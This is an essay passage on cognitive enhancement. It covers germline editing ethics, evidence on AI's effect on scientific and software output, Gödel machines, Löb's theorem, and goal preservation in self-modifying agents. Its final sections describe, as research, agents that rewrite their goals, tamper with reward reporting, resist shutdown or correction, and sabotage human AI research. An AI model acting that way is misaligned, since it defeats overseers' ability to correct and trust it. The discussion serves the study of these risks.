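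The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that holding back cognitive enhancement might delay the remedy, because moral enhancement would itself need great scientific advances. Persson and Savulescu largely accept this. They do not expect anyone to stop research on cognitive enhancement, and ask that work on moral enhancement proceed alongside it.

John Harris, another philosopher, objected that much immorality comes from prejudice and bad reasoning, which clearer thinking can correct. He also feared that a treatment that made people unable to do wrong would take away their freedom. Persson and Savulescu replied that naturally kind people are no less free than others. Their reply addresses the worry about freedom fairly well. Harris's point about reasoning holds for some wrongs, such as racism, since a racist may change his mind when he sees that his beliefs are false. It doesn't hold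 for wrongs like poisoning, where a better grasp of chemistry would only make the poisoner more effective.

The formula leaves out the ways knowledge also helps defence, such as vaccines and early detection. The 5-point gain considered earlier would put knowledge seven or eight years ahead, and would bring both new weapons and new defences forward by about as much. Persson and Savulescu's argument is more worrying for a large and sudden increase in ability, which would leave institutions little time to adapt.

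Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that many objections to enhancement come from a preference for whatever already exists. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they proposed a way to check:

1. Take a quantity that someone thinks we should not increase, such as average intelligence.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also be bad.
3. If the answer is yes, ask why the present level should be the best one, or close to it. Among all possible levels, that would be a surprising coincidence.
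4. If the person has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

Some explanations pass the first test, because evolution may have set the quantity near its best value, or the change itself may be costly or risky. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a second test that allows for such costs. In their example, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a safe gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put poison back to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had used the therapy without any poison, so it is hard to accept one outcome and reject the other.

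The philosopher Jacob Nebel (2015) questioned whether favouring the status quo is always a bias. Following G. A. Cohen, he defended the view that people can reasonably value a particular existing thing more than a somewhat better replacement, as someone may keep an old friend even if a better one could be found. This view could justify protecting a way of life, but it is a less convincing reason to keep average intelligence from rising, since most people would welcome the same rise if it came from better nutrition.

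A more practical limitation is that the reversal test concerns how intelligent people should be, not how they should get there. In the poison story, the therapy is safe and everybody gets it. Someone can agree that higher intelligence would be good and still want to ban embryo editing because it is dangerous or because only some people would get it.

### Fairness and consent

Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics, told Hunt (2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*) that she fears a future in which wealthy parents have "curated" children and the children of the poor cannot compete. Harrington estimated that the editing itself could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, but parents would also have to pay for IVF.

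Defenders of enhancement reply that rich parents already buy better schools, and that everyone benefits if an enhanced scientist finds a cure. This is true of discoveries but not of things people compete for, such as places at a famous university, where one child's advantage is another's loss. Public funding would reduce the problem, but a ban that rich parents could evade by travelling abroad would make it worse.

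Another objection is that neither the child nor any later descendant can consent to an edit. But no child consents to its unedited genes either, so the lack of consent is not enough on its own to justify forbidding editing. Parents can reasonably assume that a child would want to avoid Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood, but they have less reason to assume that a child would accept medical risks for a few IQ points. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people whose parents had designed their talents might not feel like the authors of their own lives.

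Embryo selection raises this problem less sharply because a different choice would have led to the birth of a different child, whereas an editing mistake injures an embryo that could have grown up without the injury. Researchers also cannot learn the risks of heritable editing beforehand from consenting adults because, as Zoloth remarked, a trial requires a pregnancy and a child.

In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that reversible edits would weaken the case for prohibition. Reversibility would most help descendants, who could undo a choice made generations earlier. It would help the first edited child much less if the edit had already affected the child's brain development.

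### How well the prohibition has held

The rules did not stop He Jiankui, but no other births of gene-edited children have become public since 2019. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist who wanted to edit a gene for inherited deafness, did not get approval and has not gone ahead.

Part of the reason is that editing an embryo for pregnancy takes both a skilled gene-editing laboratory and a fertility clinic. Few teams have both, and their staff could lose their licences and careers. A government or company that broke the rules to produce cleverer scientists would also wait more than two decades for any benefit, so nobody has to rush to break them for fear of falling behind. And a birth is hard to hide because the parents, doctors and nurses all know about it.

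The edit itself is easier to hide. A child with an edited variant that is common in the population looks like any other child, and outsiders would have to compare the child's DNA with both parents' to notice the edit. He Jiankui's work became known because he had registered the trial and wanted recognition for it. A clinic that wanted only its clients' money might keep quiet, so the lack of other public cases is weaker evidence than it seems that there have been none.

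The prohibition has also been easy to maintain so far, because editing is unsafe and most couples have an alternative. If both parents are carriers of cystic fibrosis, for example, about three in four of their embryos will not develop the disease, and IVF with genetic testing can identify them. Safer editing would make the prohibition harder to maintain, especially if it could also improve traits that embryo selection can change only slightly. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo expects pressure on the prohibition to appear first as "genome-editing tourism", with clinics opening where the law is loose.

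## Scientists and programmers who work with AI

Software also counts as cognitive enhancement, and unlike heritable genome editing, it is not generally banned. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that by the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of their new software functions with AI support. With use this common, any large effect should already be visible in what scientists and programmers produce.

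### Papers, citations and topics

To find out which scientists use AI, Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognize AI-assisted research from a paper's title and abstract (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). They searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The model scored 0.875 against human experts' labels, where 1 would mean no missed papers and no false alarms.

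The model picked out 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many used older methods that find patterns in data, such as image-recognition networks. A scientist who planned an experiment with a chatbot and didn't mention it would count as a non-user, so the findings apply more to data analysis than to general-purpose assistants.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

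Selection could explain much of this gap. Someone who writes many papers has more chances to use AI in at least one. Suppose that half of all scientists write 5 papers and half write 50, and that every paper has a 1% chance of involving AI. About 5% of the first group and 40% of the second would count as AI users. The users would average 45 papers and the non-users 22.5, a twofold difference, even though AI did not increase anyone's output. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage, which rules out some other explanations, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

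They also found that AI research covers less ground. They represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, took batches of papers, and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its most distant paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, and shorter in all six disciplines. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that the researchers were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. AI work clustered in topics with plentiful data, and differences in funding between topics explained almost none of the clustering.

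This finding compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Fewer than one paper in a hundred involves AI, so AI could hardly have narrowed science much. The finding is a warning about what could happen if AI research displaced other research.

A single tool can also have the opposite effect. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. AlphaFold drew scientists towards neglected proteins, perhaps because it supplied data where there had been none.

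Researchers can publish more papers without producing more knowledge. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before journals publish it. Output per author had risen since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but mostly because teams had grown. The papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before.

### From code to finished software

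Programmers leave a more detailed record, because the website GitHub stores every change they make to public projects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, some agents write code alongside the person, and others work alone on an assigned task. Many developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

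The table shows a developer's output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been:

| Stage of production | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3× |

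Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had increased since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps, measured by downloads or ratings in the first three months, had not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, but the data don't show which.

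The study is observational, and developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. Matching developers on recent activity reduces this problem, and the same method found no such effect for coding tools without AI. Randomized evidence is scarcer. In a trial by Joel Becker and colleagues (2025), experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but the trial tested the tools of early 2025. The GitHub data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Still, a bias that exaggerated the use of every tool would not easily explain why the gains shrink at each later stage.

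### How a bottleneck works

Suppose a programmer spends half the day writing code and half checking it. If AI makes the writing s times faster and the programmer divides the time saved between the two tasks, total output rises by a factor of:

1 / (½ + ½ · 1/s)

Writing twice as fast raises output by a third, and writing ten times as fast raises it by 82%. Even instant writing would only double it, because checking would still take as long as before.

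The gain is smaller if other people do the checking and have no more time than before. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and zero would mean not at all. A standard formula with this elasticity, and with equal weight on code C and human effort H, is:

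output = (½ · C⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C rises 2.8-fold and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even if C rises without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, and the real production process has more than two stages, but the example shows how a very large increase in code can produce few extra releases.

The difference matters for long-run progress. With the earlier values of λ = 1 and β = 3.1, a 2.8-fold increase in every researcher's finished work would eventually make the stock of knowledge 39% larger. A 30% increase would make it about 9% larger, which is eight or nine years of progress at 1% growth. That is slightly more than the estimated gain from raising everyone's IQ by 5 points through embryo selection, and it would begin without the 30-year wait that embryo selection requires.

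### Whether discoveries have sped up

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, checked whether the pace of discovery had changed around January 2026. Its *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms.

It had changed most in security, where researchers look for vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use. The table compares four sources. Its fourth column assumes the 2026 pace continues for the rest of the year.

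| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8× | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11× | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5× | 1.3% |

The low shares for Firefox and Microsoft may mean that people did not mention using AI, or that they searched harder for other reasons. Companies have been spending heavily on finding flaws, partly because they fear what attackers might find with AI. The number of flaws generally grew less in the most serious categories. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited, although exploitation can follow discovery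 by months or years.

METR found that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, but the change is hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 papers on combinatorics in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. AI had helped to solve three problems from established lists of open problems in 2026, too few to establish a trend. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, which was disproved by a counterexample. Solutions to the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős also became more frequent, but their dates are unreliable and the rise began in 2024, before AI was solving many of them.

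Progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration in any of seven records. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of its gains came from a language model. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement.

Slow checking can't explain this, because anyone can time a program. The ideas may be running out. The work of multiplying large matrices grows as a power of their size, and the best proven bound on that exponent fell by 0.43 between 1969 and 1990 but by only 0.0024 after 2010. Or AI companies may be finding faster algorithms for building AI and keeping them secret. METR used only public records, had AI agents collect the data, and warns that mistakes probably remain.

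### Checking 722 mathematics manuscripts

Two months after that study, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, most of them the work of an unreleased AI model. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it wanted to share new results on open problems. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and obtained 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A typical result took about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription.

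Checking has gone much more slowly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but mathematicians have read few of the papers closely, so the low count is weak evidence that the rest are correct.

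A computer can confirm every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries more about the proofs without a Lean version, some of which may contain serious errors.

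Even when a Lean proof is valid, people may not be able to rely on the accompanying paper to understand what the computer checked. In September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a proof in Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found different arguments in the code and the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem.

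Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Other mathematicians can't build on such a result until someone has worked out what it means.

Human review limits software development in a similar way. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of automated tests.

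### Experiments and choice of question

In the natural sciences, experiments often take longer than review. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, but laboratories have kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. Hill and Stein found no sign yet of more early-stage drug development on the newly predicted proteins. Even when a protein's shape is known, researchers still have to test in cells, animals and patients whether blocking it will cure a disease.

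People also have to decide which questions are worth answering. AI can suggest questions too. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the OpenAI model posed some of its own problems, because those problems were too specialized for anyone at the company to have thought of. But more questions do not help much if few people want the answers, and the new apps that hardly anyone uses suggest that software has the same problem. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth compares adding AI to science with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

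### Loss of skill among users

If human judgement is the bottleneck, it matters whether people who work with AI keep the skills they need to judge its work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the centres could have contributed to the decline.

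Two randomized experiments tested how AI assistance affects learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. It improved their practice results by 48%, but on a later exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

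These studies suggest that AI can interfere with learning when it does the part of the work that people learn from. They were short, and none followed working scientists over years. In the long term, too few people could have the experience to check what AI produces, if beginners get less practice or fewer people get the chance to start. Utrecht University reports that less experienced programmers use AI most but that only experienced ones become more productive with it. Hao and colleagues found 31% fewer junior scientists on teams that used AI.

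### Whether the lag is temporary

Many economists would expect final output to catch up. The historian Paul David argued in 1990 that electricity took about forty years to raise productivity much in American factories. Owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

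AI seems to be moving into the later stages of work too. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete helps only with writing code, whereas newer agents also help with later steps. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30%. In mathematics, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that AI systems can increasingly translate proofs into code that a computer can check. OpenAI said its model needed about 88 hours to find the Navier-Stokes solution and only 17 more to formalize and verify it.

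So far, however, the gap between growth in code written and growth in software released has widened. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by about 40% and releases by 10%, a quarter as much. With all three kinds of tool, releases rose only a sixth as much as commits. The bottleneck formula predicts this when one step keeps getting faster and the others improve more slowly. The gap would close only if AI began to improve the later steps at least as fast as the earlier ones.

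It is easier to imagine AI removing delays in software and proofs than in medicine. Once a company trusted AI's results, it could let AI review most of its code, and the delay from human review would largely disappear. AI could help a drug company choose better candidates and run fewer failed trials, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years.

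## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof

Scientists and programmers gain less from AI than they might because people have to check its work. A machine that could check its own changes with complete certainty would not need human reviewers. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003) presented a theoretical design for one. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Its evaluator, meaning whatever determines if a self-modification is kept, is therefore a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

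### The parts of the machine

The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world, for instance by steering a robot, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is the proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. Both are stored in memory that the program can read and overwrite.

The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Besides the usual axioms of logic, arithmetic and probability, they describe:

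- *the hardware*, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
- *the program*, meaning the exact contents of memory at the start, including the searcher itself;
- *the environment*, meaning how the world may respond to what the machine does;
- *costs and rewards*, such as the time an instruction takes or the penalty when a robot hits an obstacle;
- *the utility function*, which is the quantity the machine should maximize, such as its expected reward over the rest of its life.

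Schmidhuber points out that a program can contain a complete description of itself by including code that prints the whole program. The program then doesn't need to store a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on.

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, because trying all possible proofs in order of length would take far too long. The number of proofs grows exponentially with length. Each program gets a share of the searcher's time according to a probability set in advance. In round i, a program with probability P runs for 2^i · P steps, so a program with a probability of 1/8 gets 1 step in round 3 and 128 steps in round 10. If the program that works has a probability of one in a million and needs a thousand steps, the searcher will find it within a few billion steps.

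For each candidate rewrite, the searcher tries to prove one statement:

expected utility of switching to the new program at time t > expected utility of continuing to search

If the searcher succeeds before time t, the machine waits until t and hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine earns a reward every time it presses a lever, but starts with a general learning algorithm that needs a long set-up phase. A short proof shows that it would earn more by abandoning the set-up and pressing the lever. The searcher only has to show which amount is larger, without calculating either.

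### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". He means that making the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one.

A proof that switching to a rewrite is better than continuing to search already accounts for any better rewrite the machine would find later, because continuing to search includes making those rewrites. Suppose one rewrite would end the search and give the machine an expected lifetime reward of 110, while more searching would lead to another rewrite and an expected reward of 115, after subtracting the reward lost during the extra time. The machine cannot then prove that it should switch, so it keeps searching. This prevents it from settling for a small improvement that rules out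 a larger one. The proof must also count a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so the machine does not need a separate procedure for improving how it improves itself.

The theorem is weaker than the phrase "globally optimal" suggests. It applies only to rewrites that the machine makes and does not guarantee that it will make any, so a machine that searched forever without finding a proof would satisfy it. The theorem also compares a rewrite only with what this particular searcher would find, which may be much worse than the best program anyone could write.

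### Changes that the machine would miss

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that no general procedure can decide whether a self-modification is an improvement. Schmidhuber is not very worried by such results because they concern all possible programs, whereas his machine only has to find some good rewrites for the limited number of situations it will meet. That seems fair, but a more practical obstacle is that a rewrite may have a proof the machine could never find with the time and memory it has.

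Schmidhuber adds that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, humans cannot do much either. This is less convincing, because engineers constantly adopt changes that worked in tests, without any proof that they are improvements.

A valid proof can also lead to a harmful rewrite if the axioms are wrong, for example because they leave out a chip's occasional errors or describe the rewards badly. Consistent axioms do not prevent this, because they can still be false. The environment is the hardest part to describe. The rules of chess are easy to write down, but a machine that did medical research would need axioms from which it could prove that new code would lead to better treatments. Designers could make weaker assumptions, for example only that the world follows some rule a computer could calculate, but the machine could then prove much less.

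The search also uses time that the machine could spend on its task. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, warns of an "optimization trap", in which the expected gains from self-improvement are so large that a system never returns to the original problem. A Gödel machine accounts for the time spent searching, so it could prove that it should stop the search. Until it finds that proof, it divides its time between the search and the task as its designers chose.

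According to Zhang and colleagues, the builders of working self-improving systems have given up formal proof and rely on statistical estimates and tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named after the Gödel machine but uses test results to judge its changes.

### Löb's theorem

More computing power would make it easier to find long proofs, but it would not solve the problem of trusting a successor. A successor worth building will do some things better than its builder, so the builder cannot foresee everything it will do. This is Vinge's horizon again, but here the builder is a machine. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, calls this problem "Vingean reflection". Since the builder cannot check every future decision, it needs a general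 reason to expect good ones. If the successor acts only on proofs, the obvious reason is that whatever it proves is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. Let T be a set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Anyone who relies on T presumably believes that what it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. If T could prove its own consistency, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so it could prove 0 = 1. So no consistent T can prove its own consistency, which is another of Gödel's results.

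The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P":

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it proves L. Together these give P, so T proves P.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. We assumed that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
4. That statement is L. So T proves L and therefore, by step 1, P.

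### Ever weaker successors

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this theorem to self-modification. It studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor.

Suppose that an agent takes an action only after proving from axioms T that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, and would like to reason as follows:

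1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves to be safe is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. For step 2, it would have to prove from T, for every action, that if T proves the action safe, then the action really is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every action safe, including releasing a deadly virus, so a sound agent cannot complete step 2.

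The agent can complete the reasoning if its own axioms are stronger than the successor's. If T₀ is the successor's set of axioms, and T₁ is T₀ plus the statement that whatever T₀ proves is true, then an agent with T₁ can approve a successor with T₀. But the successor cannot approve an agent like itself, only one with even weaker axioms. Strengthening T₀ in this way 100 times gives T₁₀₀, and an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a line of at most 100 such successors, ending with one that has T₀.

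The designers could start with a very high number of levels, such as a million. At one rewrite a day, these would last about 2,700 years, and the lost axioms would rarely matter for ordinary engineering. The theoretical problem is more troubling. People do not usually think they must become slightly worse reasoners every time they change their minds, so the model seems to leave out something about how a sensible agent trusts itself.

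The same obstacle makes some rewrites of a Gödel machine harder to justify than they look. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But much of the value of a faster search comes from the rewrites it will find later. To prove that those will be good without examining each one, the machine would have to prove that its own axioms can be trusted. A rewrite that lets the machine reach the same answers to ordinary problems in less time is easier to justify.

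### Partial ways round

The obstacle remains for reasoners with limited memory and computing time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem that applies to them.

Complete trust would also cause problems. Suppose an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. If it fully trusts a successor with the same goal, it can prove that the successor will make sure this happens, so it doesn't press the button itself. If each successor reasons the same way about the next, nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. A deadline would prevent it, but not every goal has a natural deadline.

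A more promising approach replaces certainty with probability. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recount in *Understanding Trust*, Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent can believe that its successor is very likely to be right without proving that it is always right. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve similar successors, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

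Probabilistic reasoning about proofs needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved yet. Ordinary probability theory does not provide one, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a method, called logical induction, that works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Simple programs trade the shares, and the method sets prices so that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. A trader could exploit a share that was reliably too cheap, so the prices must reflect every pattern that such traders can find. For example, the price of a share in "this far-off digit of π is a 7" settles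 near 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digit.

A logical inductor comes to trust its future probabilities. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives it a probability of about 90% or more now. It also becomes confident that its axioms will not produce a contradiction within any given number of steps. This does not violate Löb's theorem, because high confidence is weaker than proof.

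The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that might be, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The trust covers only later beliefs of the same process, whereas self-improvement would involve switching to a better process. A machine with good beliefs could also still make bad decisions.

Relying on probability instead of proof also brings back the risk that proof was meant to remove. If each rewrite has an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that 1,000 rewrites are all safe is only about 37%. A machine that changed itself often would need extremely high confidence in each change, or some way to notice and reverse the bad ones.

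### Whether an agent would keep its goals

A machine that could predict its successor perfectly might still choose one with different goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would try to avoid this, because its goals are more likely to be achieved if its future versions share them. An agent that wants to preserve books, for instance, would not turn itself into one that enjoys burning them, because it would expect fewer books to survive. *Gödel Machines* relies on a similar idea, since the machine uses its present utility function to evaluate every rewrite, including rewrites of that function. A proposition in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) supports Omohundro's conclusion in the case of agents that modify themselves only when they expect a definite gain.

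*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the conclusion depends on how the agent values the future. It describes a program that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the program type a command that replaces its goal of winning with one that gives every outcome the maximum score.

Suppose that the program has ten games to play and would win six of them if it kept its goal. After the change it would have no reason to choose good moves, so suppose it would lose all ten. Three kinds of agent would value the command differently:

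| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Goal it expects to act on after the change | Value of changing | Value of not changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 0 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because its new goal will give all ten games full marks. It may then care only about staying switched on to collect them, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent ignores the change's effect on its later moves, so it is indifferent to the change and may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent expects to lose every game after the change, so it leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best possible strategy will make only changes that are harmless as judged by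 its original goal, which can include making itself faster.

Omohundro's argument therefore holds for realistic agents, and designers have to make sure they build that kind. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself will do, but an agent lacks this knowledge when its successor is smarter than it is. The theorem covers changes to the agent's goal but not to its evidence, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the software that reports who won.

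Goal preservation limits how an agent will modify itself, but it protects bad goals as well as good ones. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the chess program for capturing pieces, a realistic agent would resist being corrected to play to win, because it would then capture fewer pieces. An agent meant to learn its goals gradually might likewise modify itself to stop learning.

### An AI that declines to improve itself

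An agent that wants to keep its goals has a reason not to improve itself if it cannot be sure that the improved version would share them. The legal scholar Salib (2024) develops this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" only as shorthand for the system acting as if it had reasons. In Chalmers's terms, the refusal would be a motivational defeater. Good had already answered a similar idea in the story of the machine that feared for its job.

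Salib starts from the standard argument that advanced AI endangers people: capable systems can have almost any goal, tend to seek power and resources whatever that goal is, and are hard to align, meaning that it is hard to give them the goals their makers intend. He argues that this applies equally when the maker is an AI. For example, an AI's goal might be to maximize the number of paper clips that it makes itself. If it builds a more capable AI with a copy of that goal, the new AI will try to maximize its own output of paper clips, and the two will compete for steel.

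Sharing a reward signal would not solve the problem, because a trained system may learn a goal that only resembles the one its trainers rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they later put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest. The paper-clip AI may similarly have learned to value bending metal. An improved version might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting, which would be a disaster by the first AI's standards. The first AI cannot copy its learned goal into the improved version, because nobody, including the AI, knows how to read learned goals out of a neural network.

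The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: to recognize this danger, to improve itself, and to align its successors. Salib expects them in that order, because most people can follow the argument that a smarter AI could be dangerous, only a small number can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than self-improvement, an AI could improve itself without this danger. But people can already improve AI, so in that case they should soon be able to align it too.

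He also considers whether competition would force AIs to improve themselves anyway. He thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show each other their code. AIs might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

### Replies to Salib

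*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposing view. It argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

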